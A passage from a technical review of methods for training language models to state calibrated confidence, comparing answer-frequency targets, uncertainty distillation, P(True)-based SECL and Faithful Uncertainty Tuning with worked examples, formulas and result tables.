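where the bracketed term is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, use the frequency of the answer given. They take the model's main answer and compute the share of samples that match it, counting the main answer itself, so the result is never zero. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) leaves the answer itself out and asks how often the other samples agree with it. For an "A" in Group 2, the plain share is 6/10, or 0.60, and the share of the others that agree is 5/9, or 0.56. The difference shrinks as the group grows.

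The maximum answer frequency is the largest value of $f(a)$ in the group, so each question has only one. Shi and colleagues subtract it from 1 to get an uncertainty target.

Group accuracy is the share of samples that are correct. Computing it requires an answer key, but *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also calls it self-consistency and describes its targets as coming from the model's own samples, not from an outside judge of correctness. The paper reports that ten-sample "self-consistency" separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.999. That figure is so high because the count already uses the answer key, so it doesn't measure how well agreement alone predicts correctness.

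| Group | Frequency of the answer given | Maximum answer frequency | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Paris" 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2, if A is right | A 0.6, B 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 3, if B is right | A 0.6, the others 0.1 each | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 4, if "1912" is right | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | "Sydney" 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

### From texts to answers that can be counted

All of these values depend on first reducing each response to a final answer and deciding which answers are equal. The ten responses in Group 1 all give the answer "Paris", but they do so in three different strings. Comparing the raw strings would give an uncertainty of 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 instead of 0, because the most common string appears four times.

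The right rule for deciding whether two answers match depends on the type of answer. Hager and colleagues ask the model to put its final answer between tags, then remove punctuation and standardise capital letters. In Group 1 the tags would matter most, because removing punctuation and standardising capitals would still leave "It's Paris" and "Paris" as different strings. Shi and colleagues compare option letters directly, convert numbers to a common form, and check whether two formulas are mathematically equivalent. For free text they accept known aliases, or test whether each answer implies the other. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* also allows for units, so 0.5 km matches 500 m.

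In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) match options and numbers directly but use GPT-4.1 to group free-text answers to trivia questions by meaning. The maximum answer frequency is then the share of answers in the largest semantic cluster, which Nakkiran and colleagues call semantic confidence. Grouping errors distort the target. For example, merging "1912" with "1913" would reduce the uncertainty of Group 4 from 0.5 to 0.

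### What the count loses

With normalised answers, one minus the maximum answer frequency gives Groups 1 to 5 uncertainties of 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0. Groups 2 and 3 get the same target, although the answers other than A are all "B" in Group 2 and are split among four options in Group 3. Using the frequency of the given answer as the target preserves some of this difference if the training set includes minority answers, because "B" then has a target of 40% in Group 2 and 10% in Group 3.

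A small group also gives only a rough estimate of the model's true frequency. If that frequency is $p$, the standard error of the estimate from $K$ samples is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

If a model gives an answer with probability $p = 0.6$, the standard error of the estimated frequency is 0.15 with 10 samples, 0.11 with 20 and 0.05 with 100. Ten samples can't reliably distinguish a model that gives its answer 60% of the time from one that gives it 75% of the time. Ten identical answers are also weak evidence of certainty, because a model that gives an answer 90% of the time has a 35% chance of giving it in all ten samples.

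The maximum answer frequency is also biased upwards, because it is the frequency of whichever answer happened to appear most often in the sample. If a model is equally likely to answer "1912" or "1913", ten samples split five to five only about a quarter of the time, and any other split gives a maximum above 0.5. The average maximum is 0.62 with 10 samples and 0.54 with 100.

More samples reduce both problems but require more computation. Hager and colleagues drew 100 samples for each of 20,000 questions per dataset. For SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations, sampling took 350 hours on A100 graphics processors, while fine-tuning each model took three hours on two A100s.

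### Frequency and accuracy in a post-trained model

Drawing more samples doesn't close the gap between answer frequency and accuracy that Nakkiran and colleagues found in many post-trained models. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people from a graduate computer science course collected 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which dates from April 2025. They drew 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition.

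On GPQA, the full-size GPT-4.1 had an average maximum answer frequency of 0.89, but its most common answer was right only 48% of the time. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of the samples agreed, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Using the frequency as a confidence gave an ECE of 0.41, which equals the gap between 0.89 and 0.48, so almost all of the error is overconfidence. GPT-4.1 mini did better when it reasoned step by step, with an ECE of 0.22. Ding also shuffled the options and found that some of the agreement on GPQA came from a preference for an option's position.

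Higher agreement was still associated with more correct answers in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with Spearman correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Frequency is therefore somewhat useful for ranking questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, even where it overstates or understates that likelihood.

### Uncertainty distillation

Hager and colleagues correct the scale before training. In detail, their method, uncertainty distillation, works as follows:

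1. For each question in a labelled calibration set, the model writes 100 responses, each with short reasoning and a final answer.
2. The researchers normalise the answers and compute the frequency $f$ of each distinct one.
3. They mark each distinct answer right or wrong and fit an isotonic regression, which is the best-fitting curve that never slopes downwards. It converts a frequency $f$ into $c(f)$, the estimated probability that an answer with that frequency is right.
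4. They sort $c(f)$ into five bins of equal width, named from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence".
5. They append the phrase to the answer, add a randomly chosen piece of the model's reasoning that led to it, and fine-tune the same model on the result. The training set includes at most one wrong answer per question.

Suppose 45% of answers with a frequency of 0.6 are correct, and 25% of answers with a frequency of 0.4 are correct. Then in Group 2, "A" gets "medium confidence" and "B" gets "low confidence". The answer key affects the phrase only through the average accuracy at each frequency, so "Sydney" gets the same phrase as every correct unanimous answer.

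After training, the model gives an answer and a phrase in a single response. Hager and colleagues compared the trained model with semantic clustering, which draws 20 responses to each test question and measures how widely they spread over different meanings. They tested an 8-billion-parameter Ministral and a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on SocialIQA and on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. High-confidence accuracy in the table is the accuracy of answers in the top two bins.

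| | Method | AUROC | Accuracy | High-confidence accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Ministral-8B | Distillation | 0.693 | 60.1% | 76.6% |
| | Clustering | 0.667 | 57.7% | 82.1% |
| MMLU, Llama-3B | Distillation | 0.743 | 53.2% | 75.9% |
| | Clustering | 0.646 | 56.0% | 72.7% |
| SocialIQA, Ministral-8B | Distillation | 0.632 | 71.2% | 80.0% |
| | Clustering | 0.603 | 65.9% | 78.0% |
| SocialIQA, Llama-3B | Distillation | 0.784 | 65.3% | 83.3% |
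| | Clustering | 0.601 | 67.5% | 75.8% |

Distillation ranked answers better in all four settings, though only slightly for Ministral. Clustering had higher high-confidence accuracy for Ministral on MMLU, by more than five points. The comparison favours distillation because it learned from 20,000 labelled questions and because the researchers sorted the clustering scores into five bins, which creates ties that can lower AUROC. The results are good evidence that one response from a trained model can replace 20 from an untrained one, but the experiment doesn't compare two training targets.

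The method also reduced accuracy. Hager and colleagues got higher accuracy in all four settings by prompting the untrained models for an answer and a confidence. The gap was largest for Llama on MMLU, where accuracy was 61.3% without the training and 53.2% with it.

The calibration questions should be new to the model. If it has already trained on them, it may repeat the right answers from memory, and the frequencies will be a poor guide to how it behaves on unfamiliar questions. Hager and colleagues tested this with two smaller models, one of which had seen the calibration questions in earlier training. They compared distillation with a simpler score, the average probability of the answer's tokens. Distillation had the higher AUROC for the model that had not seen the questions, at 0.751 against 0.667. For the other model, its AUROC was slightly lower than that of the token probabilities,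 at 0.873 against 0.892, and its high-confidence accuracy was 87.5% against 91.2%. Developers seldom publish their training data in full, so it is hard to know whether a public benchmark is new to a given model.

### What the labelled correction adds

Steyvers and colleagues tested the correction separately, on larger models than most of this research uses. They drew ten samples per question, took the most common answer, and calculated how often such answers were correct when they had the same frequency. On MMLU-Pro, for example, a frequency of 8/10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 35%. They would then set the confidence in the training example to 0.35, with a little random noise added. For comparison, they trained GPT-4.1 mini on the uncorrected frequencies.

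| | ECE: before training | Raw frequency | Corrected | AUROC: before training | Raw frequency | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Raw frequencies accounted for essentially all of the improvement in ranking and about half of the improvement in calibration, and the labels accounted for the rest. The starting errors are unusually large because Steyvers and colleagues had removed many questions with unanimous answers from both the training and the test sets, which lowered the model's accuracy. Training left accuracy almost unchanged. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters improved in broadly the same way.

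The correction transfers only partly to other kinds of questions, because it is fitted to the training questions. A GPT-4.1 mini trained on all three datasets also improved on medical questions, where its ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18, and on legal questions, where it fell from 0.33 to 0.20. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.18. AUROC improved on all three test sets, so the model's ranking of answers by confidence transferred better than the confidence values themselves.

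The random noise was added because ten samples can produce only a few distinct frequencies. Removing it barely changed ECE or AUROC but reduced the number of different confidence values the model used on TriviaQA from 81 to 12.

### Training sets with too few low targets

A model can't learn when to state low confidence unless the training set includes low targets. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* unintentionally demonstrates this by using group accuracy as the target for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On 2,000 trivia questions, 84.6% of the groups of ten answers were either all right or all wrong.

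The preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with a target of 95%. Training lowered the model's AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509, and the trained model stated near-maximum confidence 98% of the time. A second run, which was not in the plan, used all 2,000 questions and raised AUROC to 0.774. Training with the same targets shuffled among the questions gave an AUROC of 0.501, so the improvement came from the targets, not the format.

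The successful model almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%, so both figures were too extreme by about 18 points. Most of its training targets were equally extreme. Group accuracy can take many values, but for this model and these questions it was close to a right-or-wrong label.

### A true-or-false judgement as the target

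Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, report a far worse result for answer frequency. Their method, SECL, updates a model as it works through a stream of questions, without using an answer key for the updates. They prefer P(True) as a target, which is the probability the model assigns to the token "True" when shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct.

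Models tend to agree with whatever answer they are shown, so a high P(True) may mean little. Hedna and colleagues therefore compare the answer $a$ with alternatives $d_1, \dots, d_m$. These are the other options in a multiple-choice question, or four plausible answers that the model writes itself. If $P_x$ is P(True) for answer $x$, the normalised value is

$$N(a) = \frac{P_a^{1/\tau}}{P_a^{1/\tau} + \sum_{k} P_{d_k}^{1/\tau}}$$

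The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the result favours the highest values. (The main text of the paper has $\exp(P_x/\tau)$ in place of $P_x^{1/\tau}$, but with $\tau = 0.7$ and four alternatives that version could never exceed 0.51. The appendix gives the version above, which fits the reported scores.)

With $\tau = 0.7$, an answer with a P(True) of 0.9 has a normalised value of 0.85 if each of four alternatives has a P(True) of 0.1. If each alternative has 0.8, the normalised value is 0.23, close to the 0.20 of a random choice among five. Comparing an answer with its alternatives in this way can expose a stable error that sampling would miss. For example, a model might answer "Sydney" in all ten samples but, when asked directly, give "Sydney" a P(True) of 0.8, "Canberra" 0.9, and three other cities 0.1 each. The frequency of "Sydney" is then 1, but its normalised P(True) is 0.43.

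SECL trains the stated confidence towards this value in small steps. If the model states $c$ and the normalised P(True) is $c^*$, the target for the update is

$$\hat c = c + 0.5 \cdot \text{clip}(c^* - c,\, -0.15,\, 0.15)$$

Here "clip" limits the difference to 0.15 in either direction, so one update aims to move the confidence by no more than 0.075. Each update changes a small adapter, and the changes accumulate over the stream. To save computation, training runs in bursts of 50 questions, which start when the model's entropy suggests that the type of question has changed.

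The stream had 2,000 questions, 500 each from GSM8K, MMLU, a school science test and TruthfulQA, in that order. Hedna and colleagues repeated the run for one model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, using the frequency of the most common answer among ten samples as the target.

| Target | ECE | Brier | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.170 | 0.292 | 0.510 | 57.6% |
| Maximum answer frequency | 0.432 | 0.470 | 0.443 | 56.4% |
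| Normalised P(True) | 0.050 | 0.241 | 0.587 | 57.7% |

P(True) clearly did better as a target, but an ECE of 0.050 makes the trained model look more useful than it is. A constant confidence of 57.7% would have a Brier score of 0.244, almost the same as the trained model's 0.241. For two of the other three models in the study, Gemma 2 and Phi 3.5, the Brier score after training was worse than that of a constant equal to the model's accuracy. The trained confidence also ranked the Llama model's answers less well than the target it was trained on, with an AUROC of 0.587 compared with 0.694 for normalised P(True) before training.

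The quality of P(True) also varies. For Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters, normalised P(True) was slightly worse calibrated than the confidence the model already stated. Hager and colleagues found that P(True) for the same Llama model had an AUROC of 0.550 on MMLU and 0.505 on SocialIQA, little better than guessing. However, they used a different form of P(True), without this normalisation.

### Why frequency helped in one study and hurt in another

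Overconfidence in answer frequency can't fully explain the trained model's ECE of 0.432. Hedna and colleagues argue that a trained model inherits the calibration of its target, and that answer frequency is overconfident. But on the same 2,000 questions, the maximum answer frequency had an ECE of only 0.093, so a model that had simply learned to copy it would not have ended at 0.432. With an AUROC of 0.728, the maximum answer frequency also ranked answers better than normalised P(True) did.

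A small part of the gap comes from a mismatch between answers. The frequency describes the most common of ten answers, which was right 62.4% of the time, whereas the trained model gives one answer, which was right 56.4% of the time. With an ECE of 0.093, the frequencies can't have averaged more than 0.72, so a model that copied them would have been overconfident by at most about 0.15 on average.

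Even extreme overconfidence would not fully explain the scores of the model trained on frequencies. SECL reads the stated confidence from ten bins with midpoints from 0.05 to 0.95. A model that always stated 0.95 and was right 56.4% of the time would have an ECE of 0.386 and a Brier score of 0.395. The model trained on frequencies did worse on both, so it must also have stated low confidence in some answers that were right. Its AUROC was below 0.5, which also suggests this. Training seems to have made the model's stated confidence worse instead of teaching it to report agreement.

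The update rule is a plausible cause. SECL trains on questions one at a time, in bursts that often come from a single dataset, and carries every change forward. If most frequencies in a burst are near 1, most updates push confidence up, and the model may learn to raise its confidence on all questions instead of distinguishing between them. The procedure is sensitive to its settings even with P(True) as the target. Shortening the bursts from 50 questions to 20 raised the ECE from 0.050 to 0.114. Hedna and colleagues chose their settings for P(True) and kept them for the frequency run. Hager and colleagues, by contrast, trained on a fixed set of examples drawn from 20,000 questions, which mixed high and low confidence.

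SECL also relied on labels more than its description suggests. Hedna and colleagues chose $\tau$ separately for each model, and the value they chose always had the lowest ECE of the five they report, which can't be computed without an answer key. For the Llama model, the ECE of normalised P(True) ranged from 0.065 to 0.247 depending on $\tau$, and at three of the five values it was worse than the uncorrected frequency's 0.093. So only P(True), not answer frequency, had received a simple correction based on labels.

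The experiment by Steyvers and colleagues suggests how much such a correction matters. Without it, training on frequencies left an ECE of 0.23 to 0.37. This was an improvement for GPT-4.1 mini, which started at 0.41 or more, but it would have been worse than the 0.170 at which Hedna and colleagues' model started. Whether raw frequency helps therefore depends partly on how badly calibrated the model was to begin with. The ranking results are harder to reconcile, because raw frequencies improved AUROC for GPT-4.1 mini but reduced it in SECL.

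The choice of model doesn't explain the difference. Hager and colleagues used the same version of Llama 3.2 and reached AUROCs of 0.743 and 0.784. Without the labelled correction, the model still reached 0.680 on SocialIQA. This model can learn to rank its answers from frequencies, at least on multiple-choice questions and with ordinary fine-tuning.

Frequencies can also improve calibration without any labels. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration*, weight each sample by the model's own judgement of it. If $c_i$ is the probability of "Yes" when they ask the model whether sample $i$ is correct, the target for an answer $a$ is

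$$s(a) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} c_i}{\sum_{i} c_i}$$

In Group 2, if $c_i$ is 0.9 for every "A" and 0.6 for every "B", the target for "A" rises from 0.60 to 0.69. Huang and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on a fixed set of questions from nine datasets. ECE fell in all 18 combinations of model and test set, for example from 0.137 to 0.038 for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K. AUROC rose in 13 combinations and fell in the other five.

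These figures describe the trained probability of "Yes", not a percentage that the model writes, and calibration before training was sometimes very poor. Qwen2.5-7B started with an ECE of 0.874 on GSM8K and an accuracy of 89%, meaning it almost never answered "Yes" about its own mostly correct answers. Still, the results make it unlikely that training on answer frequency without labels is harmful in itself. The damage in SECL more likely came from combining uncorrected frequencies with sequential updates tuned for another target.

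However, weighting doesn't lower the target when the model gives the same wrong answer every time. In Group 5, every sample is "Sydney", so the numerator and denominator contain the same weights and the target is 1, even if the model gives "Yes" a probability of only 0.1 each time. Normalised P(True) can fall below 1 in this case because it also scores answers that the model never gave.

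## Confidence in one claim and uncertainty about a question

In Group 2, the answer frequency is 60% for A and 40% for B. The maximum answer frequency is 60% and one minus the scaled entropy is 71%, and both stay the same whichever answer the model writes. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats uncertainty as a property of the whole distribution of answers and confidence as a property of one specific answer. If the question is the capital of France, uncertainty depends on the probabilities of Paris, Toulouse, Lyon and every other candidate, while confidence in Paris depends only on the probability of Paris.

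A model could truthfully report its confidence in one claim or its uncertainty about a question. If it sometimes answers A and sometimes B, "My answers to this question vary" is true whichever answer it gives. But "B. Confidence: 60%" applies only to B, and it overstates the model's consistency if the model gives that answer less than 60% of the time.

### Minority answers

The table compares the frequency of a single answer with two numbers that describe the whole question.

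| Group | Answer given | Its frequency | Maximum frequency | One minus scaled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 2 | B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.71 |
| 3 | A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 3 | B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.47 |
| 4 | "1912" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.70 |

Adding up the confidences in rival answers shows the mistake. If only one answer can be right, the total should be at most 100%, but assigning the maximum frequency to every answer gives 120% in Group 2 and 300% in Group 3. Using the entropy figure gives 140% for the two years in Group 4.

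*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) applies this check to multiple-choice questions by summing a model's confidence over all four options. It also reports that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the answer was presented as the user's and as high as 60% when it was presented as the model's. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) cites evidence that stated confidence is largely independent of the answer given. Question-level targets don't train a model to make its confidence depend on the answer, because every answer to a question gets the same label.

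How much harm the mistake does depends on how often the model gives a minority answer. If a model samples its answers and always states the maximum frequency, it overstates the frequency of what it says by an average of

$$\max_a f(a) - \sum_a f(a)^2$$

This value is 0.08 in Group 2 and 0.20 in Group 3. It falls to 0.01 if the model gives one answer 99% of the time, and is zero in Group 4, where neither year is in the minority. Greedy decoding also helps with short answers, because it usually produces the most common answer.

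The difference between confidence in one claim and uncertainty about a question hardly matters in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, because the answers in most of its sample groups were all correct or all incorrect. Only 164 of the 2,000 questions (8%) have training text that gives an incorrect answer and a label that counts some correct ones.

### Confidence as the absence of contradiction

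Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train models on a claim-level target. They take their definition of confidence from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, who count how many sampled answers contradict a claim $a$:

$$C(a) = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a \text{ contradicts } a_i]$$

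In all five example groups, $C$ equals the answer's frequency once differences of wording are removed. The two differ when some answers are more detailed than others. Suppose a model is asked where Barack Obama was born and answers "Honolulu, Hawaii" half the time and "Hawaii" the other half. These answers don't mean the same thing, because the first implies the second but not the reverse. A measure that counts only answers with the same meaning would give each a confidence of 0.5. $C$ is 1 for both because neither contradicts the other. Yona, Aharoni and Geva prefer this result because models often add more detail than the question needs.

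The same rule gives high confidence to vague answers. In Group 4, "some time in the 1910s" contradicts neither "1912" nor "1913", so its confidence is 1. That is reasonable because a vaguer claim is more likely to be true, but it may be less useful to the person asking.

Evasive answers are a bigger problem. Eikema and colleagues instruct their judge model to treat a reply that avoids the question, such as advice to use Google, as not contradicting an answer. Suppose the ten samples are "1912" three times, "1913" three times and an evasion four times. Each year has a frequency of 0.3, but only three samples contradict it, so its confidence is 0.7. The confidences for the two years add up to 1.4, even though the evasions are not evidence for either.

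### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues call their method Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT). They applied it to three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, in these steps:

1. The model answers each of 5,654 questions ten times, sampling from its unmodified probabilities. The questions come from PopQA, which asks for facts such as the director of a film or a person's birthplace, often about obscure subjects.
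2. For each answer, a smaller model that judges whether texts contradict each other counts how many of the other nine answers do so.
3. A table converts the resulting confidence into a phrase.
4. A 12-billion-parameter model weaves the phrase into the answer ("It is likely that..."), or a template appends it as a separate sentence ("It is likely.").
5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the original model on the hedged answers, including minority answers.

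Leaving out the answer being scored avoids biasing its confidence upward. An answer never contradicts itself, so if it were included, an answer with a true probability of 0.1 would get an average confidence of 0.19.

The phrases come from Vogel and colleagues' 2022 meta-analysis of how people interpret expressions of probability. Confidence can take only ten values because there are nine other answers. The last column shows how often the trained 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 model used each phrase on 932 PopQA test questions, with hedges written into its answers.

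| Other answers that don't contradict it | Confidence | Phrase | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | impossible | 33.9% |
| 1 | 0.11 | almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 2 | 0.22 | unlikely | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.33 | somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
| 4 | 0.44 | possible | 7.2% |
| 5 or 6 | 0.56 or 0.67 | likely | 6.4% |
| 7 | 0.78 | quite likely | 3.0% |
| 8 | 0.89 | very likely | 7.5% |
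| 9 | 1.00 | certain | 1.8% |

In Group 2, "A" becomes "likely" and "B" becomes "somewhat doubtful". In Group 3, each of the four minority answers becomes "impossible", because all nine other answers contradict it. This wording is odd because it sounds like a denial. For example, one of the trained model's answers is "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us", which is meant to give Michell as the answer, but with little confidence. More than half of the trained model's answers on PopQA use one of the two lowest phrases. The contradiction judge used in testing needs an instruction to ignore such phrases, because otherwise it can mistake them for denials.

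Hedging the answers in this way should not change which answers the model gives, because it adds a phrase without changing the claim. If 60% of the samples name A before hedging, 60% of the training texts name A afterwards. Eikema and colleagues express this with a function $f$ that hedges a response and a function $n$ that extracts the claim from a text. Because $n(f(y)) = n(y)$ for every response $y$, the claims have the same distribution before and after hedging, so a model that fitted the hedged texts perfectly would keep its original distribution of answers.

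The argument depends on training with every sample in its original proportion. But Eikema and colleagues balanced the training data across ten confidence bands. If that meant dropping or repeating samples, the proportions for a given question could change. The model that adds the hedges could also change a claim by mistake.

### What the faithfulness score measures

Averaging faithfulness over bands of intrinsic confidence stops a model from scoring well merely by sounding certain on questions that it answers consistently. Yona, Aharoni and Geva use ten equal bands. If $B_b$ is the set of responses in band $b$ and $F_i$ is the faithfulness of response $i$, their conditional mean faithful generation score is

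$$\text{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{b=1}^{10}\frac{1}{|B_b|}\sum_{i\in B_b}F_i$$

A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.5, because its faithfulness in each band equals the confidence in that band, and those values average 0.5.

*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* describes 0.5 as the score when wording is completely unrelated to confidence. That is correct for a model that always sounds certain, but not for one that always hedges. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, and confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected score is

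$$\frac{1}{2} + d(1-d)$$

The score is 0.5 when $d = 1$ but 0.75 when $d = 0.5$. A model that added "possibly" to every answer would therefore score about 0.75 without helping users decide which answers to trust. Yona and colleagues (2026) report lower scores, 0.5 to 0.7, for current leading models.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* uses a revised score, cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that a model shows. It puts the same number of responses in each band and weights the bands by width. This gives steadier estimates when some of the original bands would be nearly empty, but changes the baseline. For example, a model whose confidence is always at least 0.6 would score about 0.8 by always sounding certain.

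### How well the training works

The table shows results for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2, which Eikema and colleagues trained only on PopQA. In the last row, the model predicts its confidence as a number through an added output layer.

| | cMFG: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Accuracy: PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 23.6% | 44.7% | 66.1% |
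| Original, asked to hedge | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 24.9% | 48.0% | 69.2% |
| FUT, woven in | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 21.9% | 41.4% | 65.7% |
| FUT, appended | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 23.1% | 41.1% | 64.9% |
| FUT, number | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.78 | – | – | – |

A constant hedge would score about as well as the appended phrases, but the trained model's hedges still carry information. If each phrase counts as the midpoint of its range, assigning the same hedges to PopQA answers at random would score about 0.63 for either kind of phrase. The woven-in phrases beat this by 0.15 and the appended ones by 0.10. The predicted numbers have the highest raw score, but they cluster in the middle and never exceed 0.8, so assigning them at random would score about 0.70. Their advantage over chance is therefore about 0.11, less than that of the woven-in phrases.

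The 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 scored 0.79 with hedges woven into its answers, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 0.71. Appending hedges to Tülu's answers gave 0.59, no better than asking the untrained model to hedge. For the largest model, using a different set of phrases raised the PopQA score slightly, to 0.80. Sampling answers instead of using greedy decoding lowered it to 0.76.

FUT reduced accuracy by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points compared with the original model under an ordinary prompt. Prompting the original model to hedge increased its accuracy, so the loss compared with that prompt is larger, 1.8 to 6.9 points. However, the test counts any response that contains the right answer as correct, which favours responses that mention several possibilities.

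To test whether training changed the model's answers, Eikema and colleagues drew 20 answers per question before training and 20 after, then grouped all 40 by meaning. They measured the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each group's share of the answers. If the shares of two groups change from 60/40 to 50/50, the distance is 0.1. Two sets of samples from the original model also differ by chance, so the researchers used the distance between two such sets as a baseline. The distance between answers before and after training was only slightly larger. Appending hedges changed the answers less than asking the original model to hedge did.

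This is reassuring, but the automatic grouping was imprecise. On ten questions also grouped by hand, its adjusted Rand index against the manual groups was 0.48, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

With woven-in hedges, 50 of the 932 PopQA answers had a faithfulness below 0.5, compared with 196 with appended hedges. Of the 196, 72% contained "It is impossible" or "It is almost impossible". The model may have added these phrases to answers it gives consistently. The judge may also have misinterpreted the phrases, since Eikema and colleagues checked its assessments of decisiveness only on woven-in hedges.

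Woven-in hedges made 94 answers less faithful than the original model's, and the largest drops were on questions where the model was highly consistent. These drops are partly unavoidable because the original model, which always sounds certain, already scores nearly perfectly on those questions, and any hedge lowers the score.

A later test of FUT showed a smaller benefit and, for one model, a much larger loss of accuracy. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) applied FUT to two 8-billion-parameter models and tested them on ten tasks, including mathematics and multiple-choice questions. The average cMFG\* rose from 0.60 to 0.66 for Llama 3.1 and from 0.54 to 0.67 for Qwen3. Llama's accuracy stayed at 31%, but Qwen3's fell from 55% to 38%. FUT trains a model on one-sentence answers to factual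 questions, which may prepare it poorly for problems that need working through. Liu and colleagues also found that the trained models still expressed uncertainty unfaithfully when their confidence was low, and repeated the same hedges in longer answers.

### Answers with several claims

A question-level number cannot show which claims in an answer are uncertain. Suppose a model writes ten short biographies of the same person, all with the same birthplace but each with a different date of birth. No two biographies agree as complete answers, so the maximum frequency is 0.1 and the scaled entropy is 1, even though the model is entirely consistent about the birthplace. Readers need a separate confidence for each claim to know that they should trust the birthplace but check the date.

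Counting contradictions is also risky here, because leaving something out doesn't contradict it. If the model invents an award in one biography and doesn't mention awards in the other nine, no sample contradicts the claim, so its confidence is 1. Eikema and colleagues rarely faced this problem because they tested only short answers, at least 98% of which contained a single claim.

Liu and colleagues trained models to write a confidence score after each sentence, using consistency with other samples as the target. Their version of GRPO rewards faithfulness, accuracy, correctness calibration and the right format. They also ask the model to predict what share of its sentences have a faithful score, meaning one within 0.10 of the sampled value. If the prediction is $F_{\text{pred}}$ and the true share is $F_{\text{gold}}$, they compute

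$$Z = 1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2$$

Multiplying the faithfulness part of the training signal by $1 + Z$ for responses with above-average faithfulness gives more weight to responses where the model's self-assessment was accurate. With this factor, the average cMFG\* reached 0.84 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen3, compared with 0.77 and 0.51 without it. Accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen3.

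Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on 1,800 examples from all ten tasks to teach the format, with confidence scores computed from 20 further samples. They present the results on those tasks as generalization from PopQA alone, even though the models had already seen examples from the other nine. FUT did not include this step, so the comparison favours the newer method.

Other researchers use correctness as the target for each claim. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to add a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. A second model checks each sentence against web pages or Wikipedia and gives it a factuality score $f_i$. With both scores scaled to run from 0 to 1, the GRPO reward for stated confidences $c_i$ on $n$ sentences rises with

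$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_i\log c_i + (1-f_i)\log(1-c_i)\right]$$

As with the logarithmic reward for single answers, a model could score well by writing obvious falsehoods and giving them zero confidence. Zhang and colleagues add a reward for informativeness and report that the answers kept their length and accuracy.

They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO). Each training pair contains the same sentences twice, once with the factuality scores as confidences and once with random wrong scores, and the model learns to prefer the first. The table shows their results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, trained on questions from WildHallucinations, a set of topics from real conversations with chatbots. LUQ, an existing method, estimates confidence by comparing an answer with further samples. The ECE is a variant for graded labels, and the Spearman correlation is between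 confidence and factuality.

| | WildHallucinations: ECE | Spearman | Biographies: ECE | Spearman | PopQA: ECE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
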